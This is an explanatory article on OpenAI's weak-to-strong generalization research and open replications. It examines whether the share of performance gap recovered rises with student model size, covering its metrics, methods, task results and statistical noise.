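# Does weak-to-strong generalization improve with model size? OpenAI's claim and the open replications

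## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI reported that a large language model trained on a smaller model's error-prone answers can outperform the smaller model at the same task. They named this effect weak-to-strong generalization. They also reported that, on language tasks, larger models close more of the gap between the smaller model's score and their own best score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) presents the effect as a small-scale stand-in for a problem that AI developers expect to face later, which is how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. OpenAI calls that problem superalignment.

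Developers steer assistants such as ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably judge to be safe to run or to do what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied their paper, describes humans as "weak supervisors" relative to such a model.

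The claim about size matters because human judgement will stay roughly where it is while models improve. If stronger models recover a larger share of their ability from the same flawed supervision, the supervision problem will get easier as models improve. If they recover a smaller share, it will get harder, even though every model may still do somewhat better than its supervisors. Burns and colleagues studied this without superhuman models by using a small model in place of the human supervisor, though this substitution has its own weaknesses.

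### How the experiment works

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up general knowledge and skills. Finetuning is a much shorter stage of training that comes afterwards and uses examples of one task. Burns and colleagues started with models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained.

One of the 22 language datasets OpenAI used is SciQ, a collection of science questions with several candidate answers each. OpenAI split each question into question-and-answer pairs, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and used equal numbers of each label so that guessing scores 50%. The model's task is to classify each pair as correct or incorrect.

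1. Split the training data in half. Pairs that share a question stay in the same half, so that the small model never labels a question it has already trained on.
2. Finetune the small model on the first half, with correct labels. The result is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels, errors included.
4. Finetune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels and nothing else. The result is the strong student.
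5. Finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues intend as a measure of "everything the strong model knows" about the task.
6. Score all three models on a separate test set with correct labels.

Weak labels can be soft or hard. If the supervisor gives a pair a 70% chance of being correct, the soft label is 0.7, while the hard label is rounded to 1. Soft labels preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, so a mistake made with low confidence affects the student less than one made with high confidence. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the single move the supervisor rated most likely.

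Training the student with the ordinary loss and no added method goes by the name of naive finetuning. The loss is cross-entropy. For a soft label q and a student prediction p it equals

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and for any given q it is smallest when p = q. The training objective is therefore at its best when the student reproduces the supervisor exactly, mistakes and all. Nothing in it mentions the correct answer, which is why a student that outscores its supervisor needs explaining.

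The choice of how long to train the student also can't rely on correct labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose when to stop by measuring how often the student agreed with the weak labels on held-out examples. *weak to strong*, a replication on openly available models by the research group EleutherAI, lists four separate datasets for the same reason: one with correct labels to train the supervisor, one with weak labels to train the student, another with weak labels to decide when to stop, and one with correct labels for the final scores. While developing their methods, however, Burns and colleagues checked them against correct labels many times, though they left their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

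### The share of the gap that the student recovers

The three scores combine into one number, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score).

In an invented example, the weak supervisor scores 0.60, the student 0.70 and the ceiling 0.80. The student has gained 0.10 of the 0.20 gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. A student that stayed at 0.60 would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached 0.80 would have a PGR of 1. A student that scored below its supervisor would have a negative PGR (−0.1 for a score of 0.58), and one that scored above the ceiling would have a PGR above 1.

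Dividing by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling shows how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieved. A ten-point gain over the supervisor is nearly all of that improvement if the ceiling is 0.72, but less than a third of it if the ceiling is 0.95. The division also makes PGR sensitive to small errors in any of the three scores when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score.

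Later work has largely kept both the pipeline and the formula. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates them almost unchanged, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, use PGR to grade AI agents that search for better training methods. However, the same PGR can mean slightly different things in different studies because the score used in the formula can differ. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, while EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

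### Why a student might outscore its supervisor

Burns and colleagues explain the effect as elicitation. A large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks before finetuning. For example, they argue, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether code follows the user's instructions. The model therefore has little to learn from the weak labels about how to do the task. It only needs them to identify which of its abilities the trainer wants it to use, and labels with a fair number of mistakes can still do that.

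EleutherAI puts the same idea in terms of probability. The student could learn either of two rules: give the true answer, or give the supervisor's answer. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rule better, since they contain the supervisor's mistakes. But pretraining has made the true rule more salient to the student, which works like a higher prior probability. With limited data, this prior can lead the student to learn the true rule. Each further mistake in the labels is more evidence for the supervisor's rule, so with enough data the student learns that rule instead.

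*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on which questions each model gets right. It considers a student with 60% accuracy that trains on the labels of a teacher with 70% and ends at 75%. This can happen if each model is right on some questions where the other is wrong, because their combined knowledge can then exceed what either had alone. On this account, the student's gain depends on how much the two models' errors overlap, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

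In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that pretraining matters. Their students were hundreds of checkpoints, snapshots saved during pretraining, from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to beat the supervisor, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. This is consistent with elicitation, since an early snapshot has little to elicit. But elicitation may not be the full explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theoretical accounts that rely instead on a student with more capacity than its teacher, stronger regularization (a penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely), or training that stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors.

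### Why it might copy the errors instead

A capable student may instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, since the loss rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, naive finetuning should end in perfect imitation. The student would then agree with the supervisor on every test item and get the same score, giving a PGR of 0. The weak-to-strong generalization they observed therefore depends on training that stops well short of that point.

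Their training curves show the student beginning to imitate the supervisor. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping each run on the language tasks at its best point would have made PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. This is not a usable method, because finding that point requires the correct labels, but the difference indicates how much of the gain was lost to imitation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same sequence in a simplified network with plentiful data, where the student first corrects the supervisor's labels and overtraining can later undo some of the benefit.

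How much imitation hurts the student depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ with linear classifiers that read the internal features of a mid-sized model. In one version, the supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor perfectly and gained little. In another, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were as accurate as the first supervisor's. The student then did substantially better than its labels, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples.

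They also ran an extreme case with full finetuning, adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's label, so the strong model could easily copy it. Average PGR under naive finetuning fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. All of these errors are artificial, and neither random flips nor labels stated in the prompt resemble a real supervisor's mistakes. But the experiments show that label accuracy alone cannot predict PGR.

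A larger student model probably represents the true task better, which should make that knowledge easier to elicit. It also has more capacity to learn the patterns in the supervisor's labels, which should make it better at imitating the supervisor. Experiments are needed to determine which effect grows faster with model size.

### PGR and accuracy can move in opposite directions

Three measurements are easy to confuse: how PGR changes as the student grows and the supervisor stays the same (the student-size trend), how PGR changes as the supervisor grows and the student stays the same, and the student's raw accuracy.

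Raw accuracy can rise while PGR falls. Suppose a larger student replaces the one in the invented case. The supervisor stays at 0.60, but the ceiling rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The new student has to reach 0.75 to keep PGR at 0.5. If it reaches 0.72, it is more accurate than the old student, but its PGR is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4. PGR rises only when the student's gain over the supervisor grows by a larger percentage than the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

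Burns and colleagues ran one such experiment in image recognition. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6% in their test, supplied the weak labels. The students were simple classifiers on top of two DINO vision models, which had learned from images without labels.

| Student | Ceiling accuracy | Accuracy after weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
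| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

The stronger student is 3.5 points more accurate but recovers a smaller share of what it could have reached. Two students with different architectures are too few to establish a trend, but accuracy alone would have made supervision seem to work better for the stronger student, even though a larger share of that student's ability went unused.

The two PGR trends are usually confused because the "gap" between supervisor and student can widen in two ways. Either the student gets stronger or the supervisor gets weaker. On OpenAI's language tasks, PGR rose with a larger student and fell with a smaller supervisor. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR falls steadily as the capability gap widens, and treats this as a reason to doubt the method's use for superalignment. In that comparison, the student's ceiling stays at 0.74 while the supervisor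 gets weaker. The result is a reason to want better supervisors, but it doesn't show how a stronger student would do with the same supervisor.

The question in the title is whether PGR rises with student size when the supervisor stays the same. This most closely matches the situation superalignment is meant to address, in which models improve but their human supervisors don't. Answering it requires training at least two students of different sizes, and preferably many more, under the same supervisor. An experiment with a single pair of models can show that PGR is above zero, but PGR could still shrink as students grow.

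## What OpenAI found about student size

In their results for language tasks, Burns and colleagues claim that larger students recover more of the gap. They leave this claim out of their abstract and list of main findings, where they report only that strong students consistently beat their weak supervisors. Alongside the claim, they report that PGR falls with student size on chess puzzles and stays low on the task closest to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

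### The models and the three tasks

The supervisors and students all came from one series of pretrained models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The series does not include the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model comparable to GPT-2. Pretraining compute varies by a factor of ten million across the series, with GPT-4 at the top. Because the design and training data stay roughly the same across the series, any change in PGR between a smaller and a larger student is probably due to scale.

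Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task.

- **Language classification.** The 22 datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, inference between sentences, sentiment and other areas. OpenAI turned each of them into a two-way choice, as it did with SciQ. The students made two passes through the training data.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the moves that led to a position, written out as text, and has to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000 with the supervisor's moves as labels, in five passes. The test set had 5,000 puzzles.
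- **Reward modeling.** A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its scores guide reinforcement learning from human feedback. The data were human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. The experiment stopped at the accuracy of the reward model and did not go on to train an assistant with it.

Training also differed between tasks, because only the language students stopped early. Imitation late in training hurts the largest students most, so training without early stopping may have lowered their scores on reward modeling and chess. This can't explain much on reward modeling, where stopping each run at its best point would have added only about 5 percentage points to PGR. There is no such figure for chess, where the students trained for longest.

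### PGR rises on language tasks, falls on chess and stays low on reward modeling

| Task | PGR under naive finetuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language (median of 22 datasets) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
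| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Roughly flat or slightly rising |

PGR was above zero in nearly every combination of task, supervisor and student, which supports the first claim in this debate, that students outperform their supervisors. The second claim, that generalization improves with student size, held clearly on one of the three tasks.

The 20% figure for language tasks describes the widest differences in compute, where the supervisor is very small and the student very large. The 50% figure describes the largest students across supervisors of various sizes, so the two figures are not the start and end of one curve. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, Burns and colleagues give a median PGR of about 25%, which means about three quarters of the gap remained unrecovered even across seven orders of magnitude of compute. PGR can rise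 with student size and still end up low if the supervisor is weak enough.

The language trend is also a median. The paper plots accuracy for each dataset but shows the PGR trend only for all 22 together, and it does not state on how many of them PGR rises. On some datasets, even students trained on correct labels got worse beyond a certain size, so the ceiling fell as the student grew.

On chess, a larger student with the same supervisor recovered a smaller share of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed as the student grew, although the ceiling kept rising. The pretraining data contained many chess games, so a large model could solve puzzles before any finetuning on them when given only the moves so far. In some cases, training on a much weaker supervisor's labels suppressed some of this ability, and the student did worse than the same model without finetuning. PGR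 doesn't show this loss because its formula doesn't include the model's accuracy before finetuning.

It isn't clear why chess showed the opposite trend. It differs from the language tasks in having many possible answers instead of two, and in using hard labels, more passes through the data and no early stopping. Any of these differences might matter, and the experiments did not vary them one at a time. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the language and reward modeling results among their open questions.

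Reward modeling is arguably the most important of the three tasks for superalignment, since developers use models trained on human preferences to steer assistants. Making the student larger helped little on this task. The paper's summary comparison used a GPT-3.5-level student for reward modeling and GPT-4 for language and chess.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

To weaken the pressure to copy the supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer. With p for the student's predicted probability, q for the weak label and CE for the cross-entropy loss, the auxiliary confidence loss is

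L = (1 − α) · CE(p, q) + α · CE(p, p̂).

Here p̂ is the student's own hard answer, which is 1 if its prediction p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0, rises steadily over the first 20% of training and then stays at its maximum. That maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others.

Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the two terms are equivalent to a single loss with a blended target:

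target = (1 − α) · q + α · p̂.

Suppose the student gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, the supervisor gives it 30%, and the threshold is 0.5. Under naive finetuning the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student to reverse its answer. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student keeps its answer with less confidence. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident. Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label can no longer move the target across the threshold. The supervisor therefore has most influence early in training, when the student is learning what the task is.

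The threshold prevents a degenerate solution in which the student becomes confident that everything belongs to one class. It shifts from batch to batch so that exactly half of the examples count as 1. This relies on knowing that the classes are balanced, and Burns and colleagues say it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. The threshold made little difference for most pairs of models but helped a lot in a few settings.

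The effect of the loss depended strongly on student size. Small students did slightly worse with it than with naive finetuning. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student came close to its ceiling. This pattern makes sense if a large model's own answers are usually better than the supervisor's and a small model's are not, because making a small model more confident would then also reinforce its mistakes.

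The rise with student size is therefore much steeper with the confidence loss than without it. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because the largest students had a higher α than the rest. Burns and colleagues chose their settings on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets, with GPT-4 held out, so they are unlikely to have fitted the GPT-4 result by trial and error. But testing the effect of student size alone under this loss would require the same α for every student.

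The confidence loss did little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models got worse even with correct labels. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues say it doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data. When every prompt stated the supervisor's label, average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. EleutherAI later tested the confidence loss on open models.

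### "About half" and "about 25%"

The paper gives two different figures for naive finetuning in what seems to be the same experiment. In the introduction, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers "about half of the performance gap" on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. In the section on the confidence loss, they say the smallest supervisor and the largest student start at about 25% recovery. Both passages report nearly 80% with the confidence loss, which suggests the starting figures should match too.

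The two figures are compatible if the GPT-2-level supervisor is not the smallest one. The supervisors in the plots go down to about one ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, and PGR on language tasks rises with supervisor size, so a larger supervisor could well produce a PGR of one half where the smallest produces a quarter. The confidence loss would then bring both to roughly the same level, which is plausible because the loss helps most where the difference in compute is largest. This reading also fits an appendix caption that gives an average PGR of around 0.2 for naive finetuning, close to the lower of the two figures.

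The starting point is an inference, because Burns and colleagues never say which fraction of GPT-4's compute counts as GPT-2-level. The confidence loss adds about 55 percentage points if the starting point is 25%, but about 30 if it is 50%. In absolute terms, they place the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

### Methods for chess and reward modeling

On chess, PGR was high when supervisor and student were close in size and low when they were far apart. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment research that replaces one large step with several small ones. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. They used two intermediate models, with a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step.

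Bootstrapping raised PGR, most of all for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had under naive finetuning. The negative trend on chess thus came partly from how the supervision reached the student, since larger students could do better without a better original supervisor. However, the student's immediate supervisor in this setup is a much larger model than the original one. The result applies to a chain of models, and PGR still falls when a fixed supervisor trains ever larger chess students directly.

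In preliminary tests, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. Increasing the size of the student had not lowered PGR on those tasks, so this is what one would expect if bootstrapping helps by avoiding large steps in model size.

For reward modeling, the researchers tried to make the task more familiar to the student by first training it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. They included both good and bad answers and ignored the human ratings. This generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling models received the same extra training, so the gain does not simply reflect extra training for the student. PGR reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best point according to the correct labels, which nobody could do in practice. They acknowledge that the conversations may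 have leaked information about good answers to the student, because some of the answers came from humans or stronger models.

Many other methods brought no significant improvement, including stronger regularization through weight decay and dropout, and LoRA, which restricts how much finetuning can change a model's weights. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but not once it reached 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues did not carefully tune every method and say that some might still work. No method they tried worked on all three tasks. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, two members of the original team, have since worked on the problem with Wen and colleagues, who still describe it as open.

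### Larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors less, even though they have more capacity for imitation. The researchers measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. On all three tasks, agreement fell as student size increased. On language tasks, the fall was especially strong on items the supervisor got wrong. They also found less copying in larger students when they measured cross-entropy instead of agreement, and the result did not depend on early stopping. They call it surprising and describe it as inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse at what they are trained to do. Here that is good, because the students are trained to imitate a supervisor that makes mistakes.

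Students of every size still copied some of their supervisor's errors. Agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the two must sometimes have been wrong together. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss helped most, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

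On tasks with two possible answers, this finding is closely tied to accuracy, because a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. If w is the supervisor's accuracy, a is the rate of agreement on items the supervisor gets right, and b is the rate on items it gets wrong, then

student accuracy = w · a + (1 − w) · (1 − b).

Suppose a supervisor has an accuracy of 0.60, and a student agrees with it on 90% of the items it labels correctly (a = 0.9) and 60% of the items it labels incorrectly (b = 0.6). The student's accuracy is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70, and the two models agree on 78% of items. If a larger student has b = 0.5 and everything else stays the same, its accuracy is 0.74. So on the language tasks, copying fewer errors is largely another way of describing higher accuracy, and it isn't independent evidence that supervision improves with size.

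Lower agreement with the supervisor doesn't guarantee higher PGR, because a larger student usually also has a higher ceiling. In OpenAI's results, agreement fell on both reward modeling and chess as students got larger, but PGR barely changed on reward modeling and fell on chess. A chess student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and still choose another wrong one.

This result is in some tension with the training curves, in which students much larger than their supervisors lost accuracy late in training as they learned the supervisors' errors. The two can both be true if a large student loses more accuracy from overtraining but still copies fewer errors at the end than a small student.

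All of these measurements concern one kind of error, the mistakes of smaller models from the same family. To test how much the kind of error matters, the researchers made artificial labels for several datasets by flipping correct labels until they were as inaccurate as a real weak supervisor's. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on items where the ceiling model was least confident, or on items where it was most confident and correct. PGR varied widely between these versions even though label accuracy was identical. Students began to copy the errors much sooner when these fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, than when they were random, in which case students often kept improving throughout training. The researchers did not report how these differences change with student size, so it is unknown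 whether the rise on language tasks would still appear with a different kind of supervisor error.

### How much the largest models already know

Part of the rise on language tasks could be because very large models can do these tasks with hardly any training. Burns and colleagues checked this on seven of the datasets by prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while the few-shot prompts also contained five solved examples.

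Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. Accuracy dropped when the weak supervisor labeled the five examples, but prompting the largest students still matched or beat naive finetuning on a full set of weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better than both weak-label prompting and naive finetuning.

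So a few examples are enough to bring out much of what a very large model knows about these tasks. This supports the elicitation account of why students beat their supervisors. It also makes the trend on language tasks less surprising, and possibly less general. If knowledge of these tasks becomes easy to elicit at large sizes by almost any method, PGR will rise with student size, but that rise will be weak evidence about tasks where knowledge stays hard to elicit. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data contained material similar to many of the datasets, one of several differences they list between their setup and the supervision of superhuman models.

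Another experiment tested whether training on weak labels damages the information in the student's internal features. The researchers froze the models and used correct labels to train a linear classifier, or probe, on those features. On the original pretrained models the probe reached 72% accuracy on average, while full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. On models that had first been finetuned on weak labels, the probe reached 78%, clearly better than those models' own answers. Finetuning on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the features. This isn't a solution, because the probe needed correct labels, but it indicates that much of the unrecovered gap comes from information that is present in the model's features but not reflected in its answers.

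A limited supervisor may label some examples wrongly and be unable to label hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues studied the second problem separately by training models only on easy examples with correct labels. On a subset of the language datasets, large models often did well after this training, although adding harder examples generally improved accuracy further. Limited supervision again carried over to hard examples least well on chess. Training on easy puzzles improved the average score, but on puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2000, the finetuned models did no better than models without finetuning and sometimes slightly worse.

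### What outsiders can and cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original experiments. The smaller models in the series are not public, and the paper gives their sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The human preference data are proprietary. The 22 language datasets are public and the paper names them, but the plots label them with randomly ordered numbers, which Burns and colleagues say is for confidentiality. A reader who notices an odd accuracy result on one dataset can't find out which dataset it is. The paper uses the same numbers to identify the eight datasets used to tune the methods, so readers can compare results on those eight with results on the rest, but can't tell which datasets are in either group.

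The missing sizes matter especially for the claim that generalization improves with student size. The most detailed information on sizes is in a chess figure in the appendix, where Burns and colleagues label nine models by their share of GPT-4's compute. The largest model below GPT-4 used 10^−1.6 of that compute, or about one fortieth. If the main experiments used the same models, GPT-4 was the only student above that level. The trend at lower levels is based on several models, but the most striking results, including the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, concern GPT-4 alone.

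OpenAI released code, along with a $10 million grant programme for research on aligning superhuman models. The code is a new implementation of the method for two-way classification tasks and works with any pretrained language model one can finetune. SourceForge, which hosts a copy, also lists a module for the image recognition experiment with AlexNet and the DINO models. Neither description mentions code for chess or reward modeling, the two tasks on which PGR did not clearly rise. In the notes to the code, Burns and colleagues warn that it is not well tested and doesn't use the exact settings of the paper. They say it gives qualitatively similar results "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A seed is the starting point for the random choices in a training run. A few runs on models of similar size may therefore not show the same trend as the paper.

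### From preprint to conference paper

Burns and colleagues released the first version in December 2023 and published a revised one in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. They did not change the sentence that makes the growth claim for language tasks, the figures of 20% and 50%, or the statement that PGR on chess decreases as the student grows.

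The ICML version of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" revises several claims from the first version. In the list of main findings, Burns and colleagues softened the claim that naive reinforcement learning from human feedback "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" to "may scale poorly". For chess, they dropped a sentence suggesting that accuracy might eventually fall as students get larger. They added the figure of roughly 10% to the caption for the reward modeling results. They also removed the conclusion that bootstrapping alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors, and added the question of whether repeated training on model-made labels leads to "model collapse", a gradual loss of quality in models that learn from other models' output.

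## How noise and moving ceilings affect the recovered share

Calculating a student's PGR requires three scores and division by the difference between two of them, while accuracy is a single score. Errors too small to notice in a plot of accuracy against student size can therefore create or hide a trend in PGR.

### How errors in the three scores affect PGR

Write s for the student score, w for the weak score and c for the ceiling. With G for the gap c − w and P for PGR, P = (s − w) / G. Differentiating P with respect to each score gives the effect of a small error e:

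- an error in the student score changes P by e / G
- an error in the ceiling changes P by −P · e / G
- an error in the weak score changes P by −(1 − P) · e / G

All three effects grow as the gap shrinks. An error in the ceiling matters most when PGR is near 1, and an error in the weak score matters most when PGR is near 0. Overestimating either score makes PGR too low.

One source of error is the limited number of test items. If accuracy is a on n items, its standard error is √(a(1 − a) / n), or about 0.0145 for an accuracy of 0.70 on 1,000 items. The table shows how this error affects a PGR of 0.5.

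| Gap between weak score and ceiling | Shift in PGR from one standard error in the student score | Standard error of PGR if all three scores have independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With a gap of 0.05, chance variation in the student score alone could turn a PGR of 0.5 into 0.8. Measuring PGR as precisely at this gap as 1,000 items do at a gap of 0.20 would take 16,000 items, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. Students close in size to their supervisor usually have the smallest gaps, so the least reliable points tend to cluster at the lower end of the trend.

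An error in the supervisor's score can also change the trend across model sizes, because every student's PGR depends on that score. Suppose the true weak score is 0.60. A small student scores 0.65 with a ceiling of 0.70, and a large one scores 0.70 with a ceiling of 0.80, so both have a PGR of 0.5. If the weak score is measured as 0.62 and the other scores are exact, the small student's PGR drops to 0.38 and the large student's to 0.44, so PGR seems to rise with size. If the weak score is measured as 0.58, the small student's PGR is 0.58 and the large student's is 0.55, so PGR seems to fall with size.

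### Scoring every model on the same items

The three effects add up to zero, since 1 − P − (1 − P) = 0, so PGR doesn't change if an easy test set raises all three scores by the same amount. Researchers can therefore remove some of the noise by scoring the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the same items.

Testing the models on the same items reduces noise more when they disagree less often, because items that all of them get right or all get wrong add no error. When the student and supervisor both have accuracies near 0.70 and are tested on separate sets of 1,000 items, the student's gain over the supervisor has a standard error of about 0.020. If they are tested on the same 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.010 if exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items, but only to about 0.016 if this happens on 25%.

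The usual formula for the error of an accuracy doesn't account for the models being tested on the same items. A simple alternative is to draw many random samples from the test items, with replacement, and compute PGR on each one. The spread of the results estimates the error from the choice of test items, but doesn't include variation from retraining the models.

### When the ceiling moves

Even without noise, PGR depends on how the ceiling changes with student size. Suppose the weak score is 0.60. Student A scores 0.66 with a ceiling of 0.70, so its PGR is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. Student B is larger and scores 0.68 with a ceiling of 0.80, so its PGR is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40. B is more accurate but has a lower PGR. If B's ceiling had stayed at 0.70, its PGR would be 0.80 with the same student score.

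The direction of the trend therefore depends on the ceiling model, which is never trained on weak labels. Its accuracy can stop improving with size because the larger model is no more capable at the task, in which case the higher PGR is correct. But it can also stop improving because finetuning went badly, there was too little training data, or errors in the test labels limit the accuracy any model can reach. In those cases PGR rises even though the weak supervision has not become more effective.

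In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) show how much the ceiling can move. They trained supervisors on one source of data and had them label data from another, such as Amazon reviews by different reviewers or medical exam questions from a different country. The table gives their averages over three runs of naive finetuning with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 supervisor. Meditron is a family of medical language models.

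| Task | Student | Weak accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen2.5-14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% |
| Medical questions | Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 18% |
| Medical questions | Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 18% |

On the medical questions, the larger student's gain over the supervisor is about six times the smaller one's, but PGR is the same because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is also nearly six times as large. The smaller student's gap is only 1.9 points, so a 0.1-point change in its accuracy moves PGR by about 5 percentage points. With that much sensitivity, this comparison can't show whether PGR is flat, rising modestly or falling modestly. On the reviews, PGR rises despite a much higher ceiling. If the 14B model's ceiling had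 been the same as the 7B model's, its PGR would have been slightly above 100% instead of 50%.

The trend on the reviews also reverses with a different training method, Jeon and colleagues' RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted combination of several supervisors' labels and learns the weights during training. PGR falls from 86% for the 7B student to 54% for the 14B student, although accuracy rises from 70.2% to 71.3%. RAVEN brought the 7B student close to its ceiling but left the 14B student much further below its own.

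### How much results vary between runs

The same group measured how much PGR varies in image recognition by repeating the experiment on five random splits of the data. Like OpenAI, they used AlexNet as the supervisor and DINO ResNet-50 as the student. On ordinary images the gap was 7.7 points and PGR was 74.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.7. On blurred images the gap was 27.6 points and PGR was 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard deviation was almost five times as large where the gap was small, roughly as the formulas predict.

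Burns and colleagues reported a PGR of 57.8% for the same two models on ordinary images. The supervisor and ceiling accuracies differ by less than half a point between the two studies, so the 16-point difference in PGR comes mostly from a difference of about 1.3 points in student accuracy. The PGR difference between the studies is as large as the one between OpenAI's two DINO students. The weaker student still had the higher PGR in both studies, although Jeon and colleagues used a slightly different version of AlexNet to supervise the stronger one.

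A small spread across repeated runs doesn't mean that a result is robust. On artificially brightened images, using the standard version of AlexNet as the supervisor gave a PGR of 39.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. When Jeon and colleagues retrained AlexNet's final layer from five random starting points, PGR was 16.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The supervisor's accuracy had dropped by only two points and the ceiling was nearly the same, yet PGR differed by 23 points, far more than either standard deviation would suggest.

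Accuracy can vary much more among supervisors than among students. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, its standard deviation across ten experiments was 6.6 points for the supervisors, 1.6 for the naive students and 0.2 for the ceilings. More accurate supervisors also tended to produce more accurate students, so if students of different sizes learn from different supervisor runs, some of the apparent effect of size will come from differences between supervisors.

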